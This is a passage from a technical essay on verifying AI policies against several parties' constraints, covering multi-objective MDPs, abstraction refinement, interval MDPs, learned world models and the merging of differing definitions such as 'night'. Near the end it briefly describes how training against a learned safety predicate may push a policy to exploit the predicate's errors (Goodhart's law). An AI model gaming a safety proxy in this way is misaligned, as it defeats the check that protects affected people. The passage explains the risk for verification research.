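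In the small example, the variables y₁, y₂ and y₃ add up to 1, because the controller makes the decision exactly once. The parties' demands are

0.6y₁ + 0.5y₃ ≥ r₁ and 0.8y₂ + 0.5y₃ ≥ r₂.

For targets of 0.3 and 0.6, y₂ = 0.4 and y₃ = 0.6 is a solution. Targets of 0.4 and 0.6 have no solution because they would need three times the first probability plus five times the second to reach 4.2. That sum is 1.8 for a₁ and 4 for each of the other actions, so no mixture exceeds 4.

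### How the work grows with the number of parties

The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP. Etessami and colleagues focus on this measure because the MDP is typically far larger than the query. They add that the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the requirements if these are temporal logic formulas, although this is already true for a single formula.

A query that contains many parties' constraints is no longer small. Even a simple constraint such as the hospital's needs an automaton with two states, because once the constraint has failed, the policy should protect only the other parties. For the battery's four parties, the product has up to 16 × 734,472 = 11,751,552 states. For twenty parties with such constraints, it would have up to 7.7 × 10¹¹. Step 2 also adds an end state for every set of requirements, or 16 for four parties and 1,048,576 for twenty.

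Computing the whole Pareto curve is harder than testing one list of targets. Etessami and colleagues construct MDPs with n states in which the curve for only two goals has at least n^(c log n) corners for some constant c, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. They therefore approximate the curve with a set of achievable points, chosen so that for any achievable point, some point in the set is at least as good on every goal once its values are multiplied by 1 + ε. For a fixed set of requirements, this takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε.

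*Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) shows how computation time grows with the number of objectives when the goals concern long-run averages, such as a battery supplying at least a certain amount per hour on average. Approximating the Pareto curve takes time exponential in the number of objectives. Checking whether one list of targets can be met takes time polynomial in that number if the guarantee is joint, meaning a single probability that all the averages are high enough. If each average has its own required probability, the paper's method takes exponential time, because the policy may have to decide which averages to satisfy in which runs.

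Developers can avoid the search by training a policy by any method and then checking it against one constraint at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers produce the AI that the verifier checks. But if a check fails, the developers do not learn whether a better policy exists or whether the parties' demands conflict.

### Dividing the world instead of the parties

Another way to keep models small is to divide the system into components. Etessami and colleagues give a rule for a component M₁ whose output controls a component M₂. If M₁ guarantees φ₂ with probability at least r₂, and M₂ guarantees φ₃ with probability at least r₃ whenever its input satisfies φ₂ with probability at least r₂, then the whole system guarantees φ₃ with probability at least r₃. Checking M₂ involves two objectives, because the verifier has to rule out any controller that satisfies φ₂ often enough but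 φ₃ too rarely.

*Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) computes a Pareto curve for each component, with its exits as the goals. It bounds the curve with an inner region of points known to be achievable and an outer region that contains every achievable point. To narrow the gap, the algorithm chooses a weight for each exit and finds the policy with the highest weighted sum of exit probabilities. Finding this policy is an ordinary single-objective problem, and its solution improves both regions.

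For the three actions in the small example, equal weights select a₃, which puts (0.5, 0.5) in the inner region and shows that the two probabilities never add up to more than 1. Putting all the weight on each goal in turn gives the two ends of the curve. Weights of 3 to 5 and 5 to 1 show that nothing lies beyond the two straight lines, so five queries determine the whole curve. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (2024) combines this approach with a method that computes points only when the analysis of the whole system needs them, and stores them for reuse.

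A verifier could treat each party's violation as one more exit. A component where only two parties' constraints can fail would then need two extra exits, however many parties there are in total. If every component can violate every constraint, dividing the model into components saves much less.

### Lower and upper bounds from a game

If a shared model with probabilities is too large, the verifier can abstract it by grouping states. The abstraction should then bound the probability of a failure as well as give a yes or no. This creates a difficulty that models without probabilities do not have. The original model already leaves some choices open, such as what people do, and grouping states adds the choice of which concrete state in the group the system is in.

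Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, keep the two kinds of choice apart by turning the abstraction into a game. One player chooses a concrete state in the current group, and the other chooses among the actions that are possible there. Suppose a group contains two states with these risks of a breach:

| State in the group | Risk if the neighbours save power | Risk if they do not |
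|---|---|---|
| u | 1% | 20% |
| w | 2% | 30% |

The smallest risk the neighbours can cause is 1% in u and 2% in w, so its bounds in the abstraction are 1% and 2%. The bounds on the largest risk are 20% and 30%. If the abstraction merged the two kinds of choice, it would show only that every risk is between 1% and 30%. A verifier could not tell whether this range came from the neighbours or from the grouping, so it would not know whether splitting the group would help.

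The gap between the two bounds measures how much accuracy the grouping loses. Kwiatkowska and colleagues let the user choose the groups. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) added automatic refinement. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes a tool that also refines the groups automatically. It starts with the groups that the requirement defines, computes the bounds, and splits groups until the bounds are close enough.

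The bounds also help decide where to split. *MeGARA* (2014) looks for groups in which the choices behind the lower bound differ from those behind the upper bound. In the example, u gives the lower bound and w the upper one, so it would separate them. With several parties, the choices can differ in one group for the hospital's risk and in another for the grid company's, so a model that must give close bounds for both risks needs both splits.

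### Counterexamples with probabilities

*Probabilistic CEGAR*, by Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, extends counterexample-guided refinement to requirements such as "the probability of reaching a bad state is at most 1%". A counterexample to such a requirement is a starting state and a choice of action for every state that together make the total probability of all paths to a bad state exceed the limit. A single path may be too unlikely to exceed the limit by itself.

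The tool collects paths through the abstraction, the most probable first, until their probabilities add up to more than the limit. It then works backwards along each path to find the concrete starting states from which the path is possible. A solver finds the starting state whose possible paths have the highest total probability. If that total exceeds the limit, the violation is real. If not, the tool collects more paths. If these cannot make up the difference, the counterexample is spurious, and the tool obtains new predicates from interpolants, as in ordinary refinement.

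Suppose the regulator's 1% limit applies to the battery, and the abstraction has two bad paths:

- the charge falls below 40, with a probability of 0.6%, which is possible only if the battery starts below 60;
- the charge rises above 90, with a probability of 0.5%, which is possible only if it starts at 70 or more.

The risks of the two bad paths, 0.6% and 0.5%, add up to more than the limit. No starting state allows both paths, so the true risk is at most 0.6% if there are no other bad paths. With separate models for the hospital and the fire officer, a verifier would add the two risks using Boole's inequality and reject the policy.

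One of this group's tools, PASS, was tested on a protocol in which stations share a network cable and wait for a random time after a collision. One requirement concerns the chance that both stations deliver their messages, so it combines two parties' predicates. According to Saarland University, the abstract model was significantly smaller than the original for both requirements tested, and for at least one of them its size stayed the same when the limit on the waiting time rose. However, the tool had to examine more paths as the limit rose, so a constant model size did not mean constant work.

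### Grids that fit every party's regions

Charge and load are continuous, and random disturbances affect them. A common abstraction divides their range into cells and gives each move between cells a lowest and a highest probability, which makes an *interval MDP*. Suppose a discharge removes a random amount between 8 and 12 units, with all amounts equally likely. From a charge of 50, the chance of falling below 40 is 50%, and from 52 or more it is 0. A cell for charges from 50 to 55 therefore has an interval from 0 to 50%, while a narrower cell from 50 to 51 has one from 25% to 50%.

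The boundary of every region that any party cares about must also run along cell edges. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) gives each cell the labels, such as "safe", of an arbitrary point inside it. This is correct only if all points in the cell have the same labels.

Dividing charge and load into intervals of 10 units gives 100 cells, and the limits of 40, 80 and 90 all lie on cell boundaries. If a new party forbids a load above 75, adding a grid line there gives 110 cells. A tool that requires cells of equal width has to halve the width to 5 units, which gives 400 cells and raises the number of pairs of cells per action from 10,000 to 160,000. A limit on the difference between charge and load runs diagonally through the cells, so the verifier has to count every cell the limit crosses as violating or use cells of other shapes.

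*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) saves memory by storing the probability intervals for each variable separately. With four variables of ten bands each, an action in a cell has 10,000 possible target cells but needs only 40 stored intervals. There are still 10,000 cells. The method requires disturbances to different variables to be independent, so it would not cover a heatwave that both drains the battery and raises the load.

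Intervals also lose information about which moves have the same cause. Suppose the next night is equally likely to be cold or mild. A cold night moves the system to cell A or B, and a mild one to C or D, depending on where in its current cell it started. The probability of reaching each of the four cells is then between 0 and 1/2, so an interval MDP allows A and B with a probability of 1/2 each, as if the night were certain to be cold. If only A and B violate a constraint, the computed worst-case risk is 100% instead of 50%.

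Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, avoid this with *set-valued MDPs*, which give a fixed probability to a cluster of cells and leave open only which cell in the cluster comes next. Set-valued MDPs are also faster to solve because they need no linear programming. In *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026), they prove that refining a set-valued abstraction leads to an optimal controller and zero error in the limit, a guarantee that interval MDPs lack.

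Narrower intervals do not always reduce the error either. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) gives an example of a system with random waiting times in which they increase it. The paper conjectures that the error still tends to zero, and suggests that it may fall steadily if refinement keeps every existing boundary. With several parties, a shared model that kept every old boundary would never shrink.

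Methods that refine one abstraction for several objectives at once are hard to find. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) traces the field from the first linear programs to new types of objective and compositional methods, and adds convex optimisation of total rewards. *Policy Synthesis for Interval MDPs via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions* (2026) comes closer. It finds policies for several objectives on interval MDPs without computing a Pareto curve and tests the method on a recycling robot and an electric vehicle's battery, but leaves abstraction with known error bounds to future work.

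### Learned models that serve several parties

A similar effect appears when a machine learns the world model from data. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask which models are as good as the true one for a given purpose. The purpose consists of a set of policies and a set of functions that give each state a value. For a policy π and a function v, the *Bellman update* of a state is

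the expected value of r + γ v(s′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state under π, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Two models are *value equivalent* if they give the same updates for every policy and function in the two sets.

Adding policies or functions can only remove models from the set that qualifies, so the simplest qualifying model can't become simpler when another party adds its own score. If every policy and function is included, only the true model qualifies.

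Grimm and colleagues also bound how fast this happens. If the rewards are known, then with S states, A actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the set of qualifying models has a dimension of at most S(SA − mk), where the dimension is the number of values a modeller can still choose freely. For 100 states, two actions and two policies, the bound is 19,800 with one function, 16,000 with twenty and 0 with a hundred.

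Each new function thus lowers the bound by the same amount, whereas each independent predicate doubles the number of groups. A weighted sum of existing functions doesn't lower the bound further, so a model that works for each party's score also works for any weighted total of those scores. Expected values add up this way, but the chance that two constraints fail together depends on their combination. But one party may contribute several functions, because evaluating a policy repeats the update many times and each repetition produces a new function.

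*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that the usual ways of learning a model ignore how it will be used, so the model may represent irrelevant aspects of the world. Grimm and colleagues prove that when capacity is limited, the model that fits the data best may not be value equivalent, even if another model of the same type is. A developer who trains one world model for many parties therefore cannot assume that the best-fitting model gives the right answers about their constraints.

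## Reducing the vocabulary before verification

When a requirement forces several parties to share one model, using fewer predicates still makes that model smaller. The parties often bring several versions of the same predicate because they share a concept but draw its boundary in different places.

### Three definitions of night

Suppose three parties each forbid a different machine at night. The first forbids a pump from 22:00 to 06:00, the second a compressor from 23:00 to 07:00, and the third a crusher from 21:00 to 05:00. Their definitions of night divide the day into six cells.

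| Hours | Pump | Compressor | Crusher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:00 to 22:00 | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| 22:00 to 23:00 | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| 23:00 to 05:00 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 05:00 to 06:00 | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| 06:00 to 07:00 | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| 07:00 to 21:00 | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Each further definition of night can add two boundaries, so n parties can divide the day into up to 2n cells, and twelve parties can put every hour in its own cell. The cell counts for different concepts multiply. If night has six cells and the parties define winter in three ways with six different boundary dates, the two concepts together have 36 combinations, compared with four if each had a single definition.

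A common night from 21:00 to 07:00 leaves two time cells, day and night. With each machine either on or off, this shrinks the shared model from 48 groups to 16. The check stays sound because the new night contains each of the old ones, so any policy that meets the stricter constraints also meets the original ones. But it now rejects some harmless policies, such as one that runs the compressor at 21:00, two hours before the second party's night begins.

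Widening a definition is safe only where it makes a constraint stricter. Suppose a fourth party allows lorries to unload only at night, defined as 22:00 to 06:00. The wider night would let them unload at 21:00, which this party forbids. Its constraint must use a narrower night, such as 23:00 to 05:00, the hours that every definition counts as night. A model with both the wider and narrower nights has three cells: six hours that are night for everyone, four disputed hours, and fourteen that are day for everyone.

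The verifier can also treat a common definition as a first guess. If the policy fails only because it runs the compressor at 21:00, the verifier can restore the second party's definition and leave the other two merged. This adds one boundary, at 23:00, and gives three cells instead of six. Parties with separate models don't need a common definition, since each can use its own definition of night and have two cells.

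### Who should bear the loss

The three parties who object to noise lose nothing from the common definition of night, but the owners of the machines do, because each machine can now run for 14 hours a day instead of 16. Whoever pays for the verification, usually the developer, saves money, so there is a good case for the developer to compensate the owners or pay for the larger model. The case is weaker if nobody can check the larger model, because the owners' alternative is then a policy without a guarantee or no AI running their machines, so they also gain from the common definition.

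The loss also depends on the most demanding party. If another party forbids a fourth machine from 18:00 to 09:00, a shared definition of night that covers every party's hours must last 15 hours. The pump, the compressor and the crusher each lose five more hours, even though this party doesn't restrict them. Defining this party's night separately adds only one cell, so it seems fairer to merge only definitions that nearly coincide.

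The parties could instead all agree on 22:00 to 06:00, which also gives two cells but lets the crusher run at 21:00 and the compressor at 06:00. This changes what the second and third parties asked for, so a verifier can't do it without their consent.

### Merging descriptions that disagree

A common definition helps only if the parties know where they differ. Requirements engineering, the part of software development that works out what a system should do, has long dealt with people who use one word for different things. Easterbrook and Chechik (2001), in *A Framework for Multi-Valued Reasoning over Inconsistent Viewpoints*, let each party describe the system as its own state machine. An analyst then uses two maps to combine the machines. The signature map records which names in the descriptions refer to the same state or variable. The value map turns the parties' answers into one truth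 value, even when a party has no answer, for example because its description lacks the variable.

The most informative logic keeps every party's answer, so at 21:00 the truth value of "it is night" would be "no, no, yes". Six of the eight possible combinations occur over a day, one for each cell. The merge has moved the distinctions from the states into the truth values without removing any. The number of truth values also doubles with each additional party that gives yes-or-no answers.

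A coarser logic has three values: agreed yes, agreed no and disputed. For the night, this gives the same three cells as the wide and narrow definitions together, but it loses some agreement that the full logic preserves. If one party holds that x is true and y is false, and another holds the opposite, they agree that at least one of the two is true, yet the three-valued logic returns "disputed".

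With the three-valued merge, a definite verdict on the merged model is also correct for each party's own model, provided that only unanimous answers count as definite. Other merges need more care, as Easterbrook and Chechik show with two descriptions of how a telephone receives calls. In one, a person can put the receiver down during an incoming call without losing the connection, while in the other, putting it down always disconnects the call. They merged the two and checked four properties.

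| Property | Verdict on the merged model |
|---|---|
| If you are connected, you can hang up | true |
| If you are connected, hanging up always disconnects you | true only in the second description |
| A connection does not start until you pick up the phone | true only in the second description |
| If no caller is selected, you cannot be connected | true |

The third verdict showed that the two descriptions used the variable "connected" differently. In the first, it was already true while the phone was ringing. The fourth verdict rested on the second description alone, since the first had no variable for a selected caller. The value map treated the only available answer as undisputed.

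Easterbrook and Chechik then combined the first description with one for making calls. The second and third properties held for making calls and failed for receiving them, so the checker should have reported them as disputed, but it returned false for the combined description. The likely repair is to add a state that separates being connected as the caller from being connected as the person called. Parties who merge too much can therefore lose distinctions that their own constraints need.

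### Merging incomplete descriptions

A party may also leave things undecided. *Weak Alphabet Merging of Partial Behaviour Models* (Fischbein, Brunet and colleagues, 2012) describes systems by their actions and sorts their moves into those that are required, those that are prohibited, and those that are possible but not required. A model's *alphabet* is the set of actions it mentions, so it corresponds to a party's vocabulary.

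One example is a cash machine. Model A covers what happens after a login. Customers must be able to withdraw cash, see their balance or leave, may be able to top up a phone, and can do none of this while logged out. Model B covers failed logins. The machine may keep the card after one failure and must not allow a third attempt after two failures. Only model A includes withdrawals, and only model B includes keeping the card.

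A model *refines* another if it keeps everything the other requires and prohibits, and possibly settles some of what the other left open. To compare models with different alphabets, Fischbein and colleagues hide the actions that appear only in the more detailed model. A merge of A and B refines both and settles no more than necessary. Here the merge has seven states, while A has three and B has six. Pairing every state of A with every state of B would give up to 18.

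The merge preserves every temporal property that was definitely true or definitely false in either party's model. For example, nobody can withdraw cash while logged out in A, so the same holds in the merge. Properties that were unknown may become true or false. This guarantee is stronger than the telephone merge's, but it does not shrink the vocabulary, because the merge must include every action that appears in either party's model.

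Two models cannot be merged if they have no common refinement. That would happen if a third party required the machine to allow a third attempt, which B prohibits. The parties would then learn of the conflict before anyone had trained or checked a policy. Fischbein and colleagues give a test for compatibility, but when the alphabets differ, two models that fail it may still be compatible. Compatible models can also have several minimal merges and no least one, so somebody has to choose among them.

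The preservation result also covers only the merged description. When Fischbein and colleagues combined the cash machine with a model of its user, the combined model could get stuck, with the user trying to log in again while the machine was trying to keep the card. The combined model does not refine the cash machine's model, so the theorem does not guarantee that the machine's properties hold in it.

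### Predicates that a network learns

The three parties may care about whether people are asleep and use the hours only as a proxy. A learned predicate, such as a network that estimates from the load on the power line whether people on the street are asleep, could replace all three definitions. Dalrymple and colleagues allow this in their scale of specifications, which runs from level 0 to level 7. Level 4 consists of logical formulas whose basic predicates may be neural networks that represent human concepts.

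A proof that uses such a predicate is about the network's output. It can show that the pump never runs while the network classifies the street as asleep, but it assumes that the classification is accurate.

If the network reports sleep when people are awake, the pump stands idle needlessly, as it does when the night is too wide. If the network misses sleepers, the pump can wake them even though the proof is valid. Developers can reduce misses by lowering the network's threshold so that it reports sleep in doubtful cases, but this increases false reports. The lower threshold makes the predicate conservative in the sense of Dalrymple and colleagues, who want such predicates to be sufficient for safety without being necessary. Some misses can still occur, however, whereas the wide night provably contains every party's night.

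The remaining misses can enter the guarantee in the same way as errors in the world model. Suppose that in each step the world model is wrong with probability at most ε and the learned predicate with probability at most δ, whatever happened before. By Boole's inequality, at least one is wrong with probability at most ε + δ, so n steps pass without an error with probability at least

(1 − ε − δ)ⁿ.

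If both rates are one in a thousand, a proof covering 24 hourly steps gives a guarantee of about 95.3%, compared with 97.6% without the learned predicate. If twenty parties each bring a learned predicate with that error rate, the guarantee that all twenty constraints hold falls to about 60%. Each party's own guarantee stays at 95.3%, because its proof relies on only one learned predicate. Sharing one predicate for sleep would therefore improve the joint guarantee and shrink the model.

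The difficult part is justifying δ. A developer can measure the network's errors on test data, but the policy may lead to situations that are rare in that data. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about this in connection with Goodhart's law, since a proxy can track harm well in normal situations but fail when an AI optimises against it. If the policy is rewarded for running the pump, training may favour running it in the hours when the network wrongly classifies everyone as awake.

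Learned predicates also make verification harder. Every solver query that uses a learned predicate has to include its network, in addition to any network that chooses the actions. The world model also has to describe the network's inputs, which is easy for the load, but for a camera it would have to describe which images each state can produce. Dalrymple and colleagues point to a way around this for self-driving cars, where safety can be formalised for the whole vehicle even if nobody can formalise what it means to recognise objects correctly. The constraint is then stated in terms of collisions, and the recognition network's error becomes an assumption about one component.

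### Predicates that a planner invents

Some robot planners invent the predicates of their own world models. Typically, such a planner starts from recorded attempts at a task and generates candidates, such as "the gripper is holding the cup". It keeps those that make planning faster or more successful, and estimates from the recordings how each action changes them. In some newer systems, a model trained on images and text generates candidate predicates and uses camera images to classify each as true or false.

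Successful plans are evidence that the predicates are useful, but they don't make the resulting model sound. Transitions estimated from recordings cover only moves that occurred in them. If the cup never slipped in the recordings, the model may lack a transition in which it slips, which a sound abstraction would include. A proof on that model would then rule out something that can happen.

A verifier with a separate world model can treat invented predicates like suggestions from a language model and compute the transitions itself. Without one, the planner's predicates and transitions are the only description of the world, and their accuracy must again be estimated statistically. Nothing leads the planner to invent predicates for a party's concern unless that concern affects its task. For example, a robot that carries cups may never need to distinguish a sleeping person from one who is awake.

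### One substrate for many modelling languages

The parties may also use different kinds of models, such as differential equations for a grid company and a Markov chain for a hospital. ARIA's call for theory proposals (April 2024) asked for one or more languages able to represent many, if not all, of a long list of model types, including both of these. It also asked for ways to state and verify that two models behave identically, that one is a sound abstraction of the other, or that they differ by at most a given amount. Parallel systems would have to agree only on specified interfaces. The grid company and the hospital could then keep their own vocabularies and share only the predicates about power passing between them.

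In her 2026 thesis, Ammann calls the common basis a "meta-ontology", in which people can express, combine and refine languages for particular applications. It should handle infinite or continuous state spaces, as well as both probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. She is betting that category theory, the mathematics of objects and the relations between them, can provide this basis. *Analysis of Inconsistency in Graph-Based Viewpoints* had already used category theory to merge parties' descriptions. It represents each description as a graph and combines the graphs with a colimit, a general construction that glues structures together along their shared parts.

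Ammann also wants the software to merge different versions of a model, which she treats as a matter of infrastructure. Suppose one team extends the pump's forbidden hours to start at 21:00 while another adds a rule that the pump must run at 21:00. A tool that compares text would accept both edits because they are in different places. In Ammann's design, the software merges artefacts by their meaning and, when there is a conflict, reports which constraint the merge would violate. The system should not have to recheck everything when new facts arrive, and the 2024 call included a similar request, that small changes to a model require only small changes to its proofs. With many parties, limiting rechecks could matter as much as the size of the model, since any party may revise a definition at any time.

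These are still mostly aims. ARIA's programme page lists 22 theory projects, including one by Fernando Rosas at the University of Sussex on building world models from abstractions at several scales. In mid-2026 the page still described the main result, a dissertation-length definition of the languages, as the intended output. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead one of the projects, did publish a paper in April 2026 on Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system remains stable. Ammann lists it among the works that ground or extend the programme's thinking. It is about deriving a certificate for a whole system from those of its parts, where each part relies on guarantees from the others. That could help to divide a proof between components, but the parties would still have to settle what each of them means by "night".
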